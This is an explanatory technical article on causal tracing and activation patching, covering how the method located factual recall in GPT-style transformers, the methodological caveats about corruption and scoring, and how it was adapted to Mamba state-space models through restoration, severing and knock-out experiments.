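# Causal tracing in state-space, vision-language and text-to-image diffusion models

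## How causal tracing works in GPT-style language models and what it found there

Causal tracing is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on an input, runs it again on a damaged version of that input, and then repeats the damaged run with one internal state copied over from the first. If this restores the original output, the copied state carried the information that the damage removed. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, devised the technique to study how language models complete factual sentences. They claimed that GPT models recall a fact in the middle layers, in one type of component, at the last token of the name of the thing the sentence is about. Other researchers have since adapted the technique to models with different parts, including Mamba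 (a language model without attention), vision-language models (which answer questions about images) and diffusion models (which turn a caption into a picture).

Causal tracing builds on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in 2020. Much of the literature now uses the broader term "activation patching" for any experiment that copies internal states from one run into another.

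### The parts of a GPT-style model

A GPT-style model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position, and each layer does so by adding two terms:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one position after layer l, known as the residual stream. The term a(l) is the output of attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The term m(l) is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token,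 after the last layer. Anything it computes at the word "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown" can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries it to the last token.

### The three runs

Meng and colleagues describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The prompt gives the subject and relation ("The Space Needle is in downtown"), and the model should complete it with the object ("Seattle").

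In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt. The experimenter saves the hidden state at every position and layer and notes the probability of "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter uses the same prompt but adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The other tokens are unchanged, so the model still receives the relation but loses the subject. Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the token embeddings and drew ten noise samples for each prompt. With noise of only one standard deviation, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to measure effects within it.

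The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. The experimenter overwrites the state at one token position and one layer with its saved clean value, then lets the later computation run without further interference. Repeating this for every position and layer gives a grid of scores, which papers usually show as a heatmap.

The experimenter can also restore only the MLP output or only the attention output. Restoring one such output at a single layer had a negligible effect in most cases, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at once.

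The indirect effect is the gain in the answer's probability over the corrupted run:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect, P(clean) − P(corrupted), is how much the corruption lowers the answer's probability. Dividing the indirect effect, P(restored) − P(corrupted), by the total effect gives the normalized indirect effect, which is 0 when restoring the state doesn't change the probability and 1 when it returns the probability to its clean value. In an invented example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 in the restored run. The indirect effect is 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33 and the total effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the normalized indirect effect is 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60.

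Meng and colleagues report raw effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use the normalized form, and so does *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which traces models that fill in masked text. The 2026 paper explains that the drop in probability caused by the corruption varies widely between models, which makes raw effects hard to compare. But normalizing hides the size of that drop, so a share of 0.60 looks the same whether the noise removed 55 percentage points of probability or two.

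### What the traces found

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring hidden states recovered the answer at two sites. The late site, in the last layers at the prompt's last token, was unsurprising because the prediction comes from there. The early site, in the early to middle layers at the subject's last token, was a new finding. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of what the noise had removed.

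At the early site, restoring a ten-layer window of MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring a window of attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where its strongest window, centred on layer 32, raised the probability to 16.5%, about eight points above the corrupted run.

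To separate the role of the MLPs from that of the states passing through them, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that the clean state could not influence them. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition. Apparently, the middle MLPs must process a clean state from a low layer before it can help the answer, and by the higher layers that processing is already done.

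Meng and colleagues inferred from this that the middle-layer MLPs receive a vector that encodes the subject and output vectors that encode memorized properties of it. In their account, the MLP weights store the fact, the outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. They tested the claim that MLP weights store facts by editing the weights of a single layer.

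Individual traces varied around the averages. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". The model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame". In some traces, no subject token stood out.

Meng and colleagues also found the early site in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers had a more visible role in the last two. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models and confirmed the MLP pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families. But in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects at the subject's last token came from attention in the earliest layers.

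Their freezing test did not support this, because freezing early attention in the Qwen models hardly lowered the effect. Choe and colleagues attributed this to the test, which they think does not suppress attention enough. They then set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero over five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens still related to the subject. The counts again indicated a larger role for attention than for the MLPs. The models in their main comparison have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the result is enough to show that the MLP finding does not hold for every transformer, let alone for other kinds of model.

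### What to corrupt, what to restore, how to score

Anyone who adapts causal tracing to a new kind of model must choose what to corrupt, what to restore and how to score the output. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, restored the separate components in windows of ten layers, and scored the output by the probability of the correct answer. Each choice affects how sharp the early site looks.

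Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping, where the experimenter replaces the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens. For example, the experimenter changes "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" and checks which restored states turn "Rome" back into "Paris". Zhang and Nanda ran both versions on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. The MLP outputs at the subject's last token showed a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapping. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

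Zhang and Nanda think noise puts the model in a state unlike any in its training, so its internal mechanisms stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer) copy the right name to the end. On clean prompts, these heads placed 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" kept this pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise removed information, as intended, but also disrupted the mechanism that uses it. Restoring an earlier group of heads, which steers the name-copying heads, recovered the full preference for the right name under swapping but only about half of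 it under noise.

They therefore recommend swapping whenever possible, and using noise only when no suitable replacement of the same length exists. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. The noise level also has to be set carefully. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a level slightly below the original one can let the model recover the correct answer by itself.

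Swapping traces only the difference between the two prompts. If "Joe Biden is the leader of" replaces "Angela Merkel is the leader of", the experiment can find the states that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any component that registers "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because both prompts need those components equally. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, followed the recommendation when they applied the method to a new architecture. They replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer.

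The choice of what to restore matters because restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer separately. Zhang and Nanda compared the two for MLP layers. When they corrupted the input with noise, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak. Several layers may perform a computation together that no single layer performs, or restoring the whole window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between restored layers. In either case, a strong effect plotted at "layer 17" is the effect of restoring the whole window around layer 17.

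The choice of scoring method is the easiest to overlook. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities with an exponential formula. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Probability plots therefore exaggerate effects near a threshold and flatten them elsewhere. They can also miss components that work against the right answer, since a probability already close to zero can barely decrease.

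Both papers favor the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses it to score traces, for example by comparing the logits of "Virginia" and "Milan" as the location of Virginia State Route 33. This measure also has a weakness, because it rises even when a restored state only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

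The result for the early site depends on the scoring rule. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects at the subject's last token and divided the total by the effects at the subject's middle tokens. Under swapping, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. Under noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens together had a larger effect than the last one when scored by logit difference. The evidence is stronger for an early site that covers a region of the subject's tokens than for one at a single position.

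### A sufficient state is not a stored fact

If the peak survives all of these checks, the high indirect effect shows that the restored state is sufficient to bring the answer back while the input remains corrupted. Testing whether the state is also necessary requires the reverse experiment, which puts a corrupted state into a clean run and checks whether the answer disappears. The two experiments can give different results when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't remove the answer, because the other component still produces it.

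Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why sufficiency is easy to misread. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output restores the prediction "Prize", because that output already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. The trace therefore shows an effect only at the neuron, even though the circuit cannot work without the head.

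The same applies to any restored hidden state. The state at layer 15 comes from a run in which every earlier layer processed the intact subject, so restoring it brings in their combined result. The 8.7 points are therefore evidence that much of the information needed for the answer had reached this position by layer 15, but we can't tell from them which weights supplied it. Similarly, at the late site, restoring the final state at the last token returns the whole answer by construction, but this isn't evidence that the last layer holds all the facts.

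Restoring only MLP outputs helps narrow down where the effect comes from, but those outputs also depend on clean inputs, and restoring an MLP that amplifies an association supplied elsewhere would also have a large effect. The freezing test is better evidence because it shows that low-layer states have their effect through MLP computation, but it doesn't show what the MLPs compute. They might retrieve "Seattle", or they might combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one building, from which later layers extract the city.

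Rewording the prompt can also move the peak, which is another reason for caution. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, traced three sentences that all lead from the Eiffel Tower to Paris and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are only an illustration, but if the weights held the fact in one fixed layer, rewording the prompt should not move the peak by eight layers. Hase and colleagues compared traces with the success of weight edits and concluded that tracing shows where a model's representations carry a fact, not where to change it.

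## Tracing the internal states of a Mamba block

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023 as a language model without attention. It is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that processes tokens in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Each Mamba layer is a single block that replaces both the attention and the MLP of a transformer layer. Mamba-2.8b, the 2.8-billion-parameter model that Sen Sharma and colleagues traced, is a stack of 64 such blocks.

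The transformer finding can't apply directly to Mamba because it involves a component that Mamba lacks. Sen Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether Mamba also has an early and a late site and, if so, which part of the block produces the effects at each.

### What happens inside the block

A block receives the residual stream vector h(l−1) at each token position and sends it down two paths. The first path begins with a matrix multiplication:

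u = W_a h(l−1)

The published equation uses the block's own output, h(l), as the input here, but the surrounding equations require h(l−1). The matrix W_a doubles the length of the vector, from 2,560 to 5,120 numbers in Mamba-2.8b. Each of these numbers is a channel, and the next two steps combine information across tokens within each channel.

The first of these steps is a convolution. In each channel, it takes a weighted sum of u at the current token and the three tokens before it, then applies SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative values towards zero. The result is c. The selective state-space step then updates the channel's memory x, a short vector, and produces an output s from it. At token position i:

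x(i) = A(i) x(i−1) + B(i) c(i)

s(i) = C(i) x(i)

A(i) sets how much of the old memory is kept, B(i) sets how strongly the current token enters the memory, and C(i) sets how the memory contributes to the output. The step is "selective" because the model computes these quantities from each input. If A(i) stays at 0.9 for one entry of the memory, about 35% of what entered ten tokens ago remains. If it stays at 0.5, about 0.1% remains.

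The convolution and the state-space step form the Conv + SSM path, the only route by which earlier tokens can affect the current one within a block. Over short distances, the convolution alone can carry this influence. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found that, in a 48-layer Mamba, the convolution in layer 39 shifts names one position forward.

The second path is the gate:

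g = SiLU(W_g h(l−1))

The gate has no convolution and no memory, so it depends only on the residual stream at the current token. After the first block, that vector also contains information from earlier tokens, added by lower blocks, so the gate at "Jordan" can depend on the full name "Michael Jordan".

The block then multiplies the two paths together, channel by channel, and a third matrix, W_o, reduces the product to the length of the residual stream:

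o = W_o (s ⊗ g)

h(l) = h(l−1) + o

If the gate is close to zero in some channel, almost nothing from the Conv + SSM path gets through in that channel.

The Conv + SSM path moves information between positions, as attention does in a transformer. No part of the block corresponds as closely to the MLP. W_g and W_o process each position separately, like the two matrices of an MLP, but the input to W_o already includes information that the Conv + SSM path has moved from earlier tokens. In a transformer, an experimenter can restore the MLP's output without changing attention's output in the same layer, because the layer adds the two. Mamba multiplies the outputs of its two paths before anything reaches the residual stream, so the effect of restoring one path depends on the value of the other.

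### Two sites, but no early specialist

Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts from Relations, a dataset of subject-object pairs grouped by relation. They used six relations: the city where a place is located, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the company that makes a product. For each fact, they randomly chose a replacement subject from the same relation but with a different answer, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan.

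They restored residual stream vectors one at a time, and restored o, s and g in windows of ten layers. They scored each restoration by its normalized indirect effect on the probability of the correct answer. For comparison, they ran the same experiment on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size.

Restoring a residual stream vector had a strong effect at both sites, the early to middle layers at the subject's last token and the late layers at the prompt's last token. The late site is no more surprising here than in GPT models. The early site is more informative, especially because Sen Sharma and colleagues found it by swapping subjects, a method that nearly flattened the early MLP peak in Zhang and Nanda's tests on GPT-2 XL.

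Sen Sharma and colleagues scored their traces by probability, so it is less certain how narrowly the early site centres on the subject's last token. Scoring by logit difference might show a more spread-out early site in Mamba, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 XL.

The effects of the separate states were as follows:

| State restored | Information it depends on | Effect at the subject's last token | Effect at the prompt's last token |
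|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba: block output o | current and earlier tokens | strong | strong |
| Mamba: Conv + SSM output s | current and earlier tokens | weak | strong |
| Mamba: gate g | residual stream at the current token | very weak | weaker still |
| Pythia: MLP output | residual stream at the current token | strong | weak |
| Pythia: attention output | current and earlier tokens | weak | strong |

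The map for o looked much like the map for the residual stream, which is unsurprising because o is the only thing a block adds to the residual stream. The Conv + SSM output resembled attention, with a strong effect only at the late site. The gate's effect was larger at the subject's last token than at the end of the prompt, as expected of a component that matters mainly at the early site, but it was very small everywhere.

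Sen Sharma and colleagues found no state in Mamba that had a strong effect at the early site alone, which is the main difference from transformers. In Pythia, the MLP outputs had strong effects at the early site but not at the late one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar division in all four models it traced, with MLPs accounting for most of the effect at the early site and attention dominating at the late site.

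Effect sizes are harder to compare between the models than effect locations, because a window of ten layers covers less than a sixth of Mamba-2.8b but almost a third of Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers. A taller peak in one model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its component contributes more.

### Why the block output does more than its parts

At the early site, restoring o had a strong effect, but restoring s or g alone had little. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to isolate what W_o contributes by subtracting the effects of s and g from the effect of o. Subtracting the effect of s was enough to cancel the effect of o at the late site, but a sizeable effect remained at the early site even after subtracting both. They took this as confirmation that W_o plays a mediating role at the early site.

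The subtraction would isolate W_o only if the effects of s and g were additive, but the block multiplies s by g. In an invented channel, s is 4 and g is 3 in the clean run, while s is 1 and g is 0.5 in the corrupted run, so the product falls from 12 to 0.5. Restoring only s gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, a gain of 1.5. Restoring only g gives 1 × 3 = 3, a gain of 2.5. These gains add up to 4, but restoring both s and g gives 12, a gain of 11.5. The remaining 7.5 comes from the clean s and the clean g occurring together, and it would be there even if W_o passed the product on unchanged.

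The same reasoning probably explains the late site. At the prompt's last token, the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same word ("played", in the Jordan example), so the gate may have almost the same value in both runs. Restoring s alone would then restore nearly the whole product. At the subject's last token, the words differ, so both s and g can change, and restoring only one leaves it multiplied by the other's corrupted value.

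On this reading, the two paths together produce the early site, and no single part of the block may play the role of the transformer's MLP. The traces don't prove this, since restoring o in windows of ten layers could also have enlarged its effect. But the gate may still be important even if its effect alone is weak.

### Severing the paths

Sen Sharma and colleagues also adapted the freezing test that Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. They restored a clean residual stream vector at one token position while holding s at its corrupted values there, then repeated the test separately with g and o.

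In the Jordan example, severing s means restoring the clean vector at "Jordan" in an early layer while keeping the output of the Conv + SSM path at that position fixed at its value for Pelé. Later tokens can still draw on the clean residual stream at "Jordan" through their own state-space memory, so the test measures how much the model still has to process the subject at "Jordan" before later tokens use it.

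At the subject's last token, severing any of the three lowered the effect of clean vectors restored before about layer 27 or 28. Severing o lowered it most, followed by g and then s. Severing the gate had this effect even though restoring it did almost nothing in the first experiment. That experiment tested whether a clean gate is enough to recover the answer, while severing tests whether the answer can be recovered without one. Because the block multiplies its two paths, a corrupted gate can ruin the contribution of a clean s, even though a clean gate can't do much with a corrupted s.

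Some of the damage may also come from the mismatch between s and the gate. Multiplying Jordan's s by Pelé's gate can produce a vector that no ordinary prompt would, and the model might fail for that reason. Holding s at Pelé's values while the gate responds to Jordan could cause the same problem. The order of g and s is therefore weak evidence about which path carries more factual information.

Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that W_o plays an even larger role than W_g or the Conv + SSM path, because severing o had a larger effect. They also noted that severing o severs s and g as well, which undercuts the conclusion. When o takes its corrupted value, no change that the clean vector made to s or g can reach the residual stream at that token. Because W_o is a fixed matrix, severing o is the same intervention as severing s and g together. Comparing o with s or g alone therefore shows how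 much more damage blocking both paths does than blocking one, and none of that difference can be attributed to W_o separately.

W_o has the same weights in all three runs, so exchanging states between runs can't show that W_o stores the fact. The same limit applies to the MLPs of GPT models. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested the weights separately by editing W_a, W_g and W_o. They write on their project page that the early site suggests the model stores the fact in the restored states, which is a stronger claim than the trace can support.

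The severing experiment gives clearer evidence about layers than about components. Restoring a residual stream vector at the subject's last token had a strong effect up to layer 46 and almost none afterwards. At the prompt's last token, the effect jumped to 1.0 after layer 46, so restoring a single vector there recovered the answer completely. The model seems to move the relevant information from the subject to the end of the prompt within a few layers. The knock-out experiments also place this transfer in layers 43 to 48. In layers 47 to 50, severing o or s at the prompt's last token still lowered the effect considerably, so the blocks just after the jump continue to process the transferred information.

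These results suggest three stages. Up to about layer 28, the blocks process the subject at its last token, and a clean vector from a low layer loses much of its effect if this processing is blocked. Between about layer 28 and layer 46, the vector at that position remains useful but depends less on further processing. After layer 46, the answer depends on the end of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues found a sharper separation between the earlier and later layers in Mamba than in Pythia.

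### A single model from 2024

All these results come from one model, Mamba-2.8b, in which Sen Sharma and colleagues traced six relations. It was the largest Mamba model available when they ran the experiments in 2024. They argue that their methods would work on any state-space model, but no one appears to have published the same state-by-state trace for Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba or a later model.

The closest follow-up, *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025), studied factual recall in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. They blocked the flow of information between chosen tokens but didn't restore s, g or o. They say their method cannot explain operations within a single token, such as gating, so it leaves open whether the other models also lack an early specialist. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) cited only these two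 studies as earlier work on locating factual recall in Mamba.

There are reasons to expect differences in Mamba-2. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own timestep, which the model computes at every token to set how much the memory keeps its old contents or replaces them with new ones. (Researchers sometimes call the timestep a gate too, but it acts inside the state-space step and is separate from g.) Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads that each use a single timestep. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has 80 heads in each layer, whereas Mamba-2.8b, which is a Mamba-1 model, has 5,120 channels.

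In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found that this change makes it harder to locate a function. They studied how Mamba models respond to tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. In Mamba-1, removing the channels whose timesteps reacted most selectively to the start of a text did the most harm to predictions just after it. In Mamba-2, removing a set of heads chosen the same way also did a lot of harm, but removing a different set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first set, did at least as much.

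The size of the effect also depended heavily on which state within the block was changed. When Jiang and Zhang altered the timestep of the selected Mamba-2 heads, the model's prediction loss changed by at most 0.16 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The study examined boundary tokens rather than factual recall, and removing a component is a different experiment from restoring one. Still, anyone who traced factual recall in Mamba-2 and found a peak at one group of heads would need to check whether another group could produce the same effect.

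In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) came closer to causal tracing, though they were studying how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They corrupted prompts by randomizing the answers in the examples. At the last token of each corrupted prompt, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how far the score of the correct answer recovered. They treated the state-space output of each Mamba-1 layer as a single head.

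They then added the average outputs of the most effective heads to prompts that contained no examples. This improved the performance of a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba-1 on tasks such as naming a country's capital, and the middle layers contributed significantly. It had no significant effect on a Mamba-2 model of similar size, which is another case of a Mamba-1 result not carrying over to its successor. Wang and colleagues speculate that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism to learn from examples. Their experiment can't confirm or refute the early site because it did not corrupt a subject or restore states at the subject's last token.

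Many newer models with recurrent layers are hybrids that also contain some attention layers. Researchers have copied states between runs of these models too, but to study facts given in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. They then replaced the output of three adjacent recurrent layers at the prompt's last token with the output from a run that asked about a different word. The model answered the other question in 99% of cases. Yet when they set the output of the same three layers to zero, the model still answered every question correctly, because later attention layers compensated.

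In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) combined the saved attention memory from one context with the recurrent memory from another. Each context contained a dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's value came from the context that supplied the attention memory, and its language came from the context that supplied the recurrent memory. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, whose recurrent part is a Mamba module.

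In a hybrid, then, attention may do part of what the Conv + SSM path does at the late site in Mamba-2.8b. But looking up "wood" in a dictionary that appears a few lines earlier is a different task from recalling from its weights that Michael Jordan played basketball. Neither experiment measured where a hybrid model recalls such facts.

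## How subject information moves through Mamba, and why recall begins at the subject's last token

Restoring states shows where in Mamba-2.8b the information needed for an answer is available, but not how it gets there. To trace its route, researchers use knock-outs, in which they run the model on an ordinary prompt, block the flow of information from chosen tokens at chosen layers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls. Geva and colleagues did this with transformers in 2023. Their account resembles the one Meng and colleagues proposed, except that attention extracts only the fact the prompt asks for.

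### Why a single link is hard to cut

A transformer has an attention weight between each token and every earlier token, so an experimenter can stop information from passing directly from "Jordan" to "played" by setting one weight to zero in each attention head. Mamba doesn't store these weights. Information from all earlier tokens reaches "played" through a running memory in which "Michael", "Jordan" and "professionally" are already mixed together.

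The state-space step is linear, though, so it is possible to calculate what each token contributed. The part of the output s at position q that comes from c at an earlier position k is:

C(q) A(q) A(q−1) … A(k+1) B(k) c(k)

B(k) writes c(k) into the memory, each A shrinks it slightly, and C(q) reads out what is left. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to block a token by subtracting this term, but Mamba-2.8b could often still use that token when copying text or recalling facts.

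They attribute this to the convolution, which combines each token with the three before it. Without c(k), the memory still receives traces of token k from c(k+1), c(k+2) and c(k+3). For example, if the experimenter blocks "Jordan", part of it still reaches the memory through "professionally".

Subtracting these traces as well would require knowing each token's share of c, which the SiLU function makes hard to determine. For example, if "Jordan" adds 2 to the convolution's sum in one channel and "professionally" adds −2, the sum is 0, and SiLU(0) is 0. But SiLU(2) + SiLU(−2) is about 1.52, so applying the function to each share separately gives the wrong total.

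Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used a blunter method. At the chosen token, they replaced u, the input to the Conv + SSM path, with its average over 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Because the replacement happens before the convolution, no information specific to the token enters the path at that layer, so none can leak.

Replacing a token with an average vector has the drawback of blocking it from all later tokens at once. It also changes the processing at the token's own position, where the model computes A, B and C from the altered input. If an average vector replaces "Jordan", the memory may keep more or less of "Michael" than it normally would.

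### Where blocking lowers the answer's probability

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied this to 700 facts from the same six relations as in their traces, blocking ten layers at a time. They scored each knock-out by the relative change in the correct answer's probability:

(P(blocked) − P(clean)) / P(clean)

A score of −0.5 means that the answer lost half its probability.

Blocking the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers lowered the probability by up to 50%. These tokens specify the relation, so Sen Sharma and colleagues think Mamba passes information about the relation to later tokens in these layers.

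Blocking all the subject's tokens did the most damage in the earliest layers and at layers 43 to 48. The early loss is easy to explain, since the model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can identify the person. Layers 43 to 48 are where restoring states had shown that the answer came to depend on the end of the prompt instead of the subject. The traces swapped one subject for another, while the knock-outs left the prompt intact, so this agreement doesn't depend on one way of damaging the input.

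Blocking only the subject's last token gave a different curve. Later layers could compensate for a block in the very early layers. The probability dipped when the block covered layers around 20 or 21, which Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret as the point by which the model needs to have recognized the full name. After layer 30, the curve followed the one for the whole subject but was shallower. They suggest that the last token doesn't always hold all the subject information. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the pieces "E", "iff" and "el" are more informative than "Tower". If so, later tokens still draw on several of the subject's tokens at layers 43 to 48, although the last one is the most important.

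This experiment can't isolate the role of the prompt's last position, because blocking "Jordan" hides it from "professionally" as well as from "played". The loss at layers 43 to 48 might mean that information moves from "Jordan" to "played" directly, or that it goes through "professionally" first. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore don't strongly claim that the last position has the special role Geva and colleagues found for it in transformers.

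### Blocking one token from another

Endy and colleagues returned to cutting individual links. They used an earlier finding that the state-space step can be rewritten as a table of weights resembling attention, with a separate table for each channel in Mamba-1. The entry for tokens q and k is the factor that multiplies c(k) in the formula above:

M(q, k) = C(q) A(q) … A(k+1) B(k)

Setting M(q, k) to zero stops k from contributing to q and leaves the other entries unchanged. Mamba-2's state-space step is mathematically a form of attention without the usual normalization, so the table M has a more direct meaning in Mamba-2. The standard code never computes this table because skipping it is faster, so Endy and colleagues rewrote the layer to build it explicitly.

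Within a layer, setting M(q, k) to zero has the same effect as subtracting the term that Sen Sharma and colleagues had tried to subtract. Endy and colleagues don't alter the convolution either, so information can still leak through it. They defend the method by noting that it reproduces patterns known from transformers. That argument is fair when blocking causes a large loss, because the link must then have carried something useful, but when the loss is small, the information may have arrived through the convolution instead. In a prompt as short as "Michael Jordan professionally played", the convolution can connect "Jordan" to "played" directly.

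The main comparison used 672 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing weight edits. Every model in the comparison completed these facts correctly. Endy and colleagues tested Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-2 models with 355 million to 1.5 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, which, unlike Falcon-H1, is not a hybrid. They also ran the experiment on three Llama 3 and two Mistral models. In each case, they blocked the flow of information from one source to the prompt's last token, nine layers at a time.

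| Source blocked from the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | loss in late-intermediate layers | loss in late-intermediate layers | loss in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation words | loss in later layers, then a sharp gain | loss in later layers, then a gain | loss in the earliest layers, fading later |
| The last token itself | loss in later layers, then a sharp gain | little reliance | little reliance |
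| First token of the prompt | little reliance | little reliance | strong reliance |

The result for the subject is the most consistent, and it also held for Llama 3 and Mistral. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers lie at roughly 70% of the depth. Layers 43 to 48 of Mamba-2.8b lie at 67% to 75%, so the two studies agree. The match is only approximate because Endy and colleagues label each window by its first layer. They also found that at least part of the subject information goes directly to the last token, which Sen Sharma and colleagues could not establish.

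Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the relation words from all later tokens and found losses in early-middle layers. Endy and colleagues blocked them only from the last token and found losses in later layers. These findings could both be right, because the relation words may exchange information with one another in the early-middle layers and affect the last token only later. Blocking them from the last token alone would leave the earlier exchange intact.

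The gains are harder to explain, and Endy and colleagues leave their cause to future work. When they blocked the last token's link to itself across the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the correct answer's probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Blocking the final layer alone was enough to produce this rise.

Cutting a link can't give the model a fact it lacked, but it may exaggerate whatever preference the model already has. The correct token was already the top prediction for every fact in the test, so this would push its probability towards 1. If this is right, some of the losses elsewhere may also reflect a general disturbance rather than missing information about the fact.

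The damage from a knock-out also depends on window size. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, and knock-outs did much more damage there than in larger models. With smaller windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

### Which channels carry the subject

Endy and colleagues also tested which channels (they call them features) carry information from the subject to the last token. Each channel's learned weights set how quickly its memory fades, although the timestep adjusts the rate at every token. They called the slowest-fading third of the channels "context-dependent" and the fastest-fading third "context-independent", then removed one group at a time by setting its output to zero.

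Removing the slow third of the channels from the subject's links to the last token did almost as much harm as removing all of them, while removing the fast third had little or no effect. This held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba.

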